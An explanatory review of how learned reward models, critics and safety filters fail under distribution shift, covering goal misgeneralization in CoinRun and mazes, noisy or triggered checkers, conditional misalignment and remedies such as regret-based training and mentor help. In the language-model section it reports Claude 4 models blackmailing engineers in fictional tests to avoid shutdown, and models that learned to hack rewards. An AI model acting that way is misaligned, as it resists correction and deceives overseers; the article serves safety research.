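# How filters learned from reward behave when conditions change

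## What a learned reward-based filter is and how its inputs can shift

Many AI systems use a learned score to decide which outputs or actions to allow. A chatbot may write eight answers and show only the one with the highest score, and a robot may check each movement against a danger score before making it. Engineers train the score on examples labelled with a reward, a number that measures how well things went, or with human judgements used in place of reward. The score is reliable for inputs that those examples cover well and much less reliable for others.

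A reward-based filter consists of an evaluator (the learned function that produces a score) and a rule that uses the score to pass, rank or reject inputs. The phrase is not an established term. Here it covers reward models, value functions, safety value functions and a few related functions. They share a structure and a weakness, which is that their scores do not adjust when conditions change after training.

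### Reward, return and the scores learned from them

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off more or less at random. After many episodes, its policy is to heat below 70°F and stop above it.

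The next reward alone is a poor guide wherever the effort comes first and the payoff later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thermostat that holds the right temperature forever earns a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the room starts cold and takes two unrewarded steps to warm up, the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

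A value function predicts numbers like that 8.1. It is defined as $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$, the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. A variant, $Q(s,a)$, also takes the action as an input. Researchers often call a value function that guides training a critic. A reward model predicts only the reward itself or the human preference that stands in for it. For a language model, it takes a prompt and a finished answer and outputs one number.

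A reward model and a value function react differently to change, because a value function includes a forecast. Suppose the heater breaks. A room at 70°F is as good as before, so a thermostat's reward model is still right, but the values learned with a working heater are now too high. Both functions are only stand-ins for the intended reward, the one the designers care about, which the agent may never observe. A proxy is a stand-in that matches the intended reward in training but may differ from it later.

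### From candidate to fallback

A filter first receives a candidate, which may be an answer, an action, a plan or a training example. An evaluator then scores it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 evaluators for robots, defines this step as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. In the survey, the context holds the observations and the goal, and the candidate can be anything from a short burst of movement to an entire policy. A rule then turns the score into a decision. If the decision is a rejection, whatever the system does instead is the fallback.

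Control engineers have written this structure down most explicitly. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that computes a safety margin $\Delta(s,a)$, a fallback policy, and an intervention mechanism that decides when the fallback applies. Most existing mechanisms are binary:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } \Delta(s, a_{\text{proposed}}) > \Delta_{\min} \\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

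*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a softer rule. Its monitor measures the stopping margin, which is the room that would be left if braking started now. When the margin falls below a threshold, the filter blends the proposed command with a braking command at a fixed ratio.

When a filter rejects an action, whatever replaces it must also be safe, so the fallback needs as much care as the score. According to *Physical AI* (Wan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, a safety filter needs correct optimization, fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, physically feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimization fails. In one planner the survey describes, every plan ends by braking to a stop, so when no new candidate passes, the robot finishes its last verified plan and halts. Another system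 asks a person for help when several actions remain plausible. A filter that only ranks candidates has no fallback, so it picks the top one even when all of them are bad.

Such filters are used in at least four ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several answers to one prompt and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. Filters can also block actions. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a project on assisting racing drivers, describes a last-resort filter that intervenes only when a safety value function reaches zero, which means the car is about to leave the set of states in which it can be kept safe. Lambert describes rejection sampling, a training method in which a reward model screens candidate answers and the language model then trains on those that pass. Finally, a filter can help an agent choose among plans. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences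 and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a reward model learned from human preferences guides the choice among plans that the agent has tried out in a world model, a learned simulator of what its actions lead to.

The demands on the score depend on how it is used. Wan and colleagues group the uses by whether any process searches for candidates that score well. When a filter screens a fixed set of recordings, nobody produced those recordings to score well, and errors tend to average out. When the score serves as a training reward or a runtime gate, the process that produces the candidates pushes towards whatever passes, and one rare region of wrong scores can make the evaluator unusable.

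Researchers in different fields call the evaluator a reward model, critic, verifier, judge, monitor or success detector. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers in language-model training and found the literature "scattered across communities that rarely cite one another". The review overlaps only partly with the robotics survey, and many of the verifiers it covers are hand-written programs rather than learned functions. A fault found in one kind of evaluator is a reason to look for it in other kinds, but doesn't show that they have it.

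### What can change after training

"Distribution shift" has the same trouble with names. Broadly it means a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it now meets. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that some authors compare whole trajectories, others the states and actions visited, and others the training and deployment datasets. Their own taxonomy starts from a single step of interaction. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes action $a$, the state becomes $s'$, and a reward $r$ arrives. The probability of the whole step splits into factors:

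$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

A separate mechanism generates each factor, and a shift means that at least one mechanism has changed. The first factor is a separate mechanism only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, generate every later state. The experiments change one mechanism at a time in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal, where the agent sees only a patch around itself. The change comes at episode 250, and learning continues for 150 more episodes.

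| Mechanism | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side; goal and obstacles stay put |
| Observation | Local view centred on the agent | The same view, displaced by one cell along both axes |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell at every step |
| Reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −0.1 per move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the goal |
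| Policy implementation | Agent picks actions from full-precision numbers | Agent picks actions from rounded numbers |

The last row stands for what happens when engineers compress a network to run on cheaper hardware.

Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, five times each. Every change lowered the average success rate of every algorithm, but which algorithm suffered most depended on the change. Moving obstacles hurt PPO the most, while DQN recovered to near its earlier level. The displaced view caused sharp drops in DQN and A2C and a small one in PPO. Five runs on a toy grid are weak evidence about which algorithm is best, but they show that a system can withstand one kind of shift and fail under another. These agents also had an advantage over a frozen filter because they could keep learning after the change.

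Each kind of change harms a filter differently. A new starting point leads to states that were rare in the evaluator's training. A displaced view corrupts the evaluator's input even though the world is unchanged. Moving obstacles make a value function's forecast less accurate, though a reward model that scores only outcomes may still work. A change in the reward mechanism is the hardest to deal with, because the correct score can change while the inputs look exactly as before, so checking the inputs won't reveal it.

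Other shifts can also go unnoticed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent whose camera shows which side it is on. At first, 70 per cent of its episodes begin on the left. Later only 30 per cent do, but the camera now swaps left and right, so the agent still appears on the left at the start of 70 per cent of episodes. Two mechanisms have changed, but the observations don't reveal this until the agent moves and sees its movements mirrored.

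Their definition leaves out changes that come only from the agent's own learning, since no mechanism has changed. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but for a filter it would omit perhaps the most important case, because the agent's learning still produces candidates unfamiliar to the evaluator. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two causes of input shift in language model training. The prompts may differ from those used to collect people's preferences, or the prompts may stay the same while the newly trained policy writes different answers.

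The second cause has a simple mathematical form, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the starting policy. The usual training objective favours high scores and penalizes distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy that does best on it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

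where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by $3\beta$, the odds of that answer against a correctly rated one come out about twenty times ($e^3$) higher than an accurate score would make them. Errors in the generous direction therefore attract candidates.

Gupta and Joshi report an example of this drift in a verifier that had no reference answer to compare against. It rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 per cent once a stronger model was writing them. Filtering training data can itself cause a similar change. Wan and colleagues point out that once a robot's attempts are filtered by score, the remaining attempts come from a different pool than the one engineers used to calibrate the threshold, so the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

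A score can stay reliable while the policy changes, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides good evidence of this. It followed a judge built to give well-calibrated probabilities through 100 training steps and 25,600 answers. The judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, a slight but consistent underestimate. However, 100 steps is a short run. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, one checker's scores diverged from the truth at about step 250 and another's near step 450.

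### Competence, noise and confident error

When a shift does harm, it helps to know whether the agent lost its competence or kept it and pursued the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes both failures in a small gridworld. One agent had in effect memorized a path, and it got stuck when the experimenters moved its starting point. Another kept walking purposefully when they moved the goal, but arrived at the wrong place. The second failure is goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines as behaviour that fits some other goal while the agent still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game. A filter can do little for an agent that is merely stuck, since none of the candidates the filter receives is any good.

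The evaluator can also become noisy, so that its scores are wrong at random. For an evaluator that only passes or fails, let $\rho^+$ be the share of bad candidates it passes and $\rho^-$ the share of good ones it fails. Gupta and Joshi give the average score for a candidate whose true reward $r^*$ is 0 or 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

If both error rates are 20 per cent, good candidates average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but good candidates still score higher on average, and training can average over thousands of scores. In one experiment in their review, a language model trained with flipped rewards on 40 per cent of its questions still reached 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test, against 75.85 per cent without noise. A different model collapsed at 30 per cent, so the tolerance varies. A runtime veto can't average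 out its errors in this way. With the same error rates, it lets through one in five dangerous actions and triggers the fallback for one in five safe ones.

The worst case is an evaluator that keeps giving high scores to the wrong thing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add decimal numbers, using a correct checker to which they had added faults. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a clean checker. The model had learned to write Python-like code and put an arbitrary number where the output should be. With "Certainly" as the trigger word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. The checker's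 error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur. Because the researchers planted the faults, the experiment shows what a consistent error can do, but not how often learned evaluators contain one.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes how a learned reward can come to rely on the wrong feature. A robot that watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when the people meant to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage. Its scores would then be clear and repeatable but wrong, failing a dry book near the laptop and passing a full glass above a camera. The plan-weighing agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* appears to have relied on colour in a similar way, using grey to identify road and green to identify grass. It coped when either colour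 changed alone but did much worse when both changed, so testing one change at a time would have missed the problem.

Amin and colleagues also describe a reward function that was trained on packing a paintbrush and may give molding clay an arbitrary value, although both are art supplies. Across many unfamiliar objects, such values look like noise, but a fixed network gives the same object the same value every time. A policy trained against that network can therefore find the objects whose values happen to be high, which turns the noise into a consistent error.

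## How a trained agent comes to value the wrong feature

An agent can learn to value the wrong feature even when every reward it receives is correct. This happens when two features always occur together in training, because each reward then supports both equally. The robot that kept coffee away from laptops had this problem, since people cared about water damage. Researchers have measured the effect more closely in simple games, where they can move one feature away from the other and see which one the agent follows.

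### Why reward cannot separate features that occur together

Imagine a game in which a coin always sits beside a wall, and reaching them earns a reward of 10. An evaluator scores each scene by adding up what is in it, with a weight for each feature. The coin has size 1 in the image and the wall has size 3, so the score is

$$\hat r = 1 \cdot w_{\text{coin}} + 3 \cdot w_{\text{wall}}$$

Training requires only that this total come to 10. A coin weight of 10 and a wall weight of 0 meet that requirement, as do weights of 0 and 3⅓, or −5 and 5. More training on the same scenes can't rule out any of these pairs, because they all predict the same reward in those scenes.

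The training method therefore determines which weights the agent learns. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and the size of its feature, so the wall's weight grows three times as fast as the coin's. If both start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 3 until the total reaches 10, at weights of 1 and 3 (1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10). These weights also have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit, at 10, compared with 100 for the solution that uses only the coin and about 11 for the one that uses only the wall.

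This evaluator makes no mistakes in training. If the coin and the wall later appear separately, the coin scores 1 and the wall scores 9. A filter with a threshold of 5 would reject the coin and pass the wall.

Scenes that show one feature without the other remove the ambiguity, but this may take a long time. Suppose one training scene in a hundred shows the coin alone, still worth 10. Only a weight of 10 on the coin and 0 on the wall then fits every scene. But gradient descent corrects the total for coin and wall together about 1,100 times faster than it corrects how that total is divided between them. If training stops when the average error looks small, most of the value will still be on the wall.

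*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. It classifies the levels of a game by whether they distinguish a proxy from the intended reward. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended reward, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than a margin $C$.

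Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, and the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the best possible return, say within $\varepsilon$ of it, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with the proxy policy. If a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment is distinguishing, such a policy can lose more than $\beta C$. The proof doesn't show how often training ends with such a policy. That depends on which features a given network learns most easily.

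### CoinRun, the mazes and the keys

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

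An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also counted how often it would have hit an invisible one. The agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicts, which suggests the coin still had some influence on them. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further.

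The same team built three other tests:

- In the first maze, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Spreading the cheese over a small region near the corner didn't cure this, and the agent relied on location until the region was quite large.
- In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem).
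- In a game of keys and chests, only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed its inventory.

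The reward was right in all of these games, but the agents earned little of it after the shift. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, in which the measured reward stays high. An agent can also learn a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly, as in the keys and chests game. Collecting keys was useful and happened more often than opening chests, which probably made the agent learn to value keys more easily.

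The most relevant result for filters concerns the critic, which these agents had alongside an actor that chose the moves. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, yet the actor went straight through it every time it got there (n = 114). The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. This critic would have been no use as a check on the actor, because it neither valued the coin nor reflected what the actor was pursuing.

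Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) qualify the result from the second maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze. They noticed that shrinking the original image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

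A computer stores an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel, so training gives it no reason to prefer one. Agents that came to rely on the green channel then followed green lines, and agents that relied on the red channel followed the gem. With plain black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between those lines accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

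The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one fully competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Engineers who retrain an evaluator on the same kind of data can therefore get one that behaves differently when conditions change, even if its training scores are the same.

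### Predicting which feature an agent will favour

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which feature an agent would come to value when training left the choice open. They trained agents on one or two goals in succession. The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

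Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each. They then continued training copies of these agents with each of the eight red and black objects, which produced 96 more agents and a total of 108 for the main analysis. For the test, they added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

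Nothing in training told the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked this by giving each object a single score for each agent and predicting choices from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores like chess ratings can describe an agent's preferences only if they are consistent, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In a wider set of about 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73 per cent of the time, excluding near-ties. The agents had consistent preferences after the shift, whether or not those were the intended ones.

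Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross had more influence than any other feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black. This is roughly the opposite of the colour preference in the earlier maze, so neither result supports a general rule that agents prefer colour or shape. Their preferences seem to depend a good deal on how the objects look on the agent's screen.

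Earlier training also affected what an agent valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage increased the value of that feature and limited how much value the new one gained. For example, after training on a red diamond, training on a red cross increased the value of red, but crosses gained much less value than in an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably.

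The coin-and-wall example shows why we should expect both effects. Suppose earlier training has given the coin a weight of 4. Coin and wall together score 4 at the start of the new stage, so only 6 of the 10 points remain to be explained. Gradient descent divides these in the usual ratio and ends at weights of 4.6 for the coin and 1.8 for the wall. The coin keeps the weight it had, and the wall ends below the 3 it would have reached without the earlier training.

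Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, latent policy gradients, is a richer version of this calculation. They represent an agent by ten hidden numbers $w$, in place of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $\phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$, which they call the saliency matrix, describes how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If training runs until it settles, with no distracting object present, each stage changes the hidden numbers as follows:

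$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's present value and a target, $\tau^{-1}$, which reflects how effectively agents pursue their goals. The update is the smallest change to $w$ that closes this gap. If the goal consists of coin and wall with sizes 1 and 3, the target is 10, there is no spillover and the weights start at zero, the update again gives weights of 1 and 3.

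The fitted matrix also reproduces the difference between crosses and diamonds. If an agent starts from zero and trains on a red cross, the formula assigns about 67 per cent of the object's value to its shape and 33 per cent to its colour. For a red diamond, it assigns 56 per cent to colour.

Brown and Young applied the method using one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The table compares the method's predictions with those of simpler methods. The error is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and observed choices, and zero would be perfect.

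| Method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted on single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Even scores fitted directly to each agent's observed choices, rather than predicted from its training, left an error of 0.092, so the method closes most of the available gap. The method correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, or 79.03 per cent after the researchers removed the outcome in which an agent reached neither object. Using the whole training history helped a lot, but accounting for its order added little on average, even though order had a large effect in some cases.

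Each agent in this study had one random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, although the many related training histories partly make up for it. All the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm, and no training history had more than two stages. The method shows that preferences after a shift can be predicted from training, but nobody has yet fitted it to anything as large as a language model.

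### Language models and the move from chat to tools

Language models can learn to behave differently in different contexts, and reward from one context does little to determine how they behave in another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to show how badly generalization can fail. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before multiple-choice science questions. The questions under the two labels were identical.

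They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under B, and Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name. After training on 1,500 transcripts, the model answered as each character about half the time.

The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, with a reward for correct answers but not for using a particular name. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0 because the model now almost always answered as Alice, who refuses under B. Training on label B instead produced the same pattern with the labels reversed.

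The model behaves like a mixture of policies with adjustable shares:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Barzdukas and colleagues worked out how reward changes each policy's share of the mixture if the policies stay fixed. Each share, $w_i$, depends on an adjustable number, $\eta_i$, which training changes at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training questions and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal shares, and on label A Alice's average reward is 0.6 and Bob's is 0. The mixture's average is 0.3, so Alice's number rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Training continues to favor Alice until Bob's share is close to zero and the model almost never answers under label B.

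A larger version had six labels and twenty policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. After training on A, D and F, the model got about 60 per cent right under those labels and none right under B, C and E.

Another version used years as labels. Each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions moved the model mostly to the policy with a 2025 cutoff, and training on 2026 questions moved it to the one with a 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. In such a case, frequent retraining on recent data would look successful after every update but still fail on the next year's questions.

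The effect also appeared in larger models and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. However, the researchers planted the policies themselves, so their experiments show that this failure is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

Some evidence of context-dependent behaviour comes from more ordinary training. It builds on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced this in an open-source reinforcement learning environment, where models that learned to hack the reward became more misaligned on other evaluations.

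Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether adding good training data removes misalignment or only hides it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent for a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code. When they trained the model on the insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation, code-like prompts could still bring back the misbehaviour.

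Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in 2025, in a model that had gone through later training from human feedback. The 2025 study was about reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, so the pattern isn't confined to fine-tuning on planted bad examples.

A model's context changes greatly when it starts to use tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of chat without tools. The researchers considered whether other parts of training had encouraged the blackmail and concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Chat data had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for models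 that acted through tools. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, but it is unflattering and experiments support it.

In one of those experiments, Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios similar to the blackmail test and trained a model on responses that a language-model judge had approved. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. The results were worse when they selected responses with the preference model from Claude's own training, which is a reward model in the sense used here. They believe that this preference model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such settings, which would mean that it had the same weakness as the model it was supposed to correct.

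In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 144 simulated tasks with tools. Most of the tasks were legitimate requests with a hidden risk. For example, a user with a full disk might ask the agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it should keep important files. All 19 open-weight models in the study scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity when they should have gathered information.

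These models had been through safety training, but that training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests rather than to carry out reasonable ones carefully. The scores may therefore be low more because nobody had taught the models this skill than because a learned value failed to transfer.

Plaut then trained four of the models on safety in these tasks and afterwards on helpfulness alone. On average, 84 per cent of the safety gain survived the second stage. Values from earlier training also persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, and in Plaut's models this persistence was welcome.

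### Adding the missing examples to training

The most direct repair is to train on cases in which the proxy and the intended reward disagree. The share of such cases an agent needs varies a lot. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough for a large improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried shares from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three maze games of their own. With ordinary training, which samples levels at random, agents in two of the games (cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests) pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough.

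If useful levels are rare, training can look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return that the current policy $\pi$ gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A training program that keeps choosing high-regret levels will therefore give the mouse more and more levels with the cheese outside the corner, until it stops ignoring the cheese. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case regret is also provably within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mixture of the available levels.

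In practice, the method often worked with fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all its variants worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed about ten times as many. The method's weakness is its reliance on an estimate of the best possible return, usually the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and understated the regret. One of the more advanced variants then did worse than random sampling. When the researchers supplied the exact best return, the same variant remained robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

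The proof depends on training being able to reach cases that distinguish the features, and on the reward being correct in those cases. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze but hard to meet elsewhere. If no available level separates the features, the proxy policy has zero regret, so regret can't reveal the problem.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to supply the missing information. They showed GPT-4 Turbo runs from mazes in which the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. In 80 per cent of queries, it identified that the agent might be confusing the cheese with the location. They then moved the cheese around, recorded 158 runs and had GPT-4 compare them in pairs. They trained a reward model on its preferences and used the reward model to continue training the agent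 in the original mazes.

This improved results for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training and made no difference for three. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the same place. That fits the coin-and-wall example, since even a better reward model can't correct a corner-seeker that takes the same path as a cheese-seeker in every training maze.

More varied training also helped when the setting changed from chat to tool use. Kutasov and colleagues took Claude's existing chat-based safety exercises, added descriptions of tools and varied the instructions. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but misbehaviour on the agentic tests still fell substantially.

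Training examples don't always have to resemble the new setting. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on about 85 million tokens (word fragments) of scenarios similar to the test, with responses that explained the model's reasons, the misalignment rate fell to about 1 per cent. Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma lowered the rate just as much, although these chats contained no tools and the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma. This result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the rate was 19 per cent. Training on good chat data can therefore improve a model's behaviour as an agent, so the chat format was not the only problem with the earlier safety training.

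### Asking a mentor for help

Engineers can't foresee every shift, so another repair lets the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent then filters its own actions, with a supervisor as the fallback. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins, and whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

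The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do. They tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities the agent gave to its actions. They set the thresholds from the range of values seen in ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for instance, made the agent ask at about 20 per cent of steps. The agent did better with each of the five measures than without help, even when it asked rarely, and no measure was clearly better than the others.

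However, the agent mostly asked for help too late. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. It usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. A runtime filter that behaved this way would ask for help only after the harm had occurred.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a separate model that measures how much an input differs from the training data. They applied one version to the raw image and another to the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the uncertainty measures. But asking the mentor for help at random moments also beat the uncertainty measures by a wide margin and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the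 coin. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from having a competent mentor make some of the moves, and little from recognizing an unfamiliar situation.

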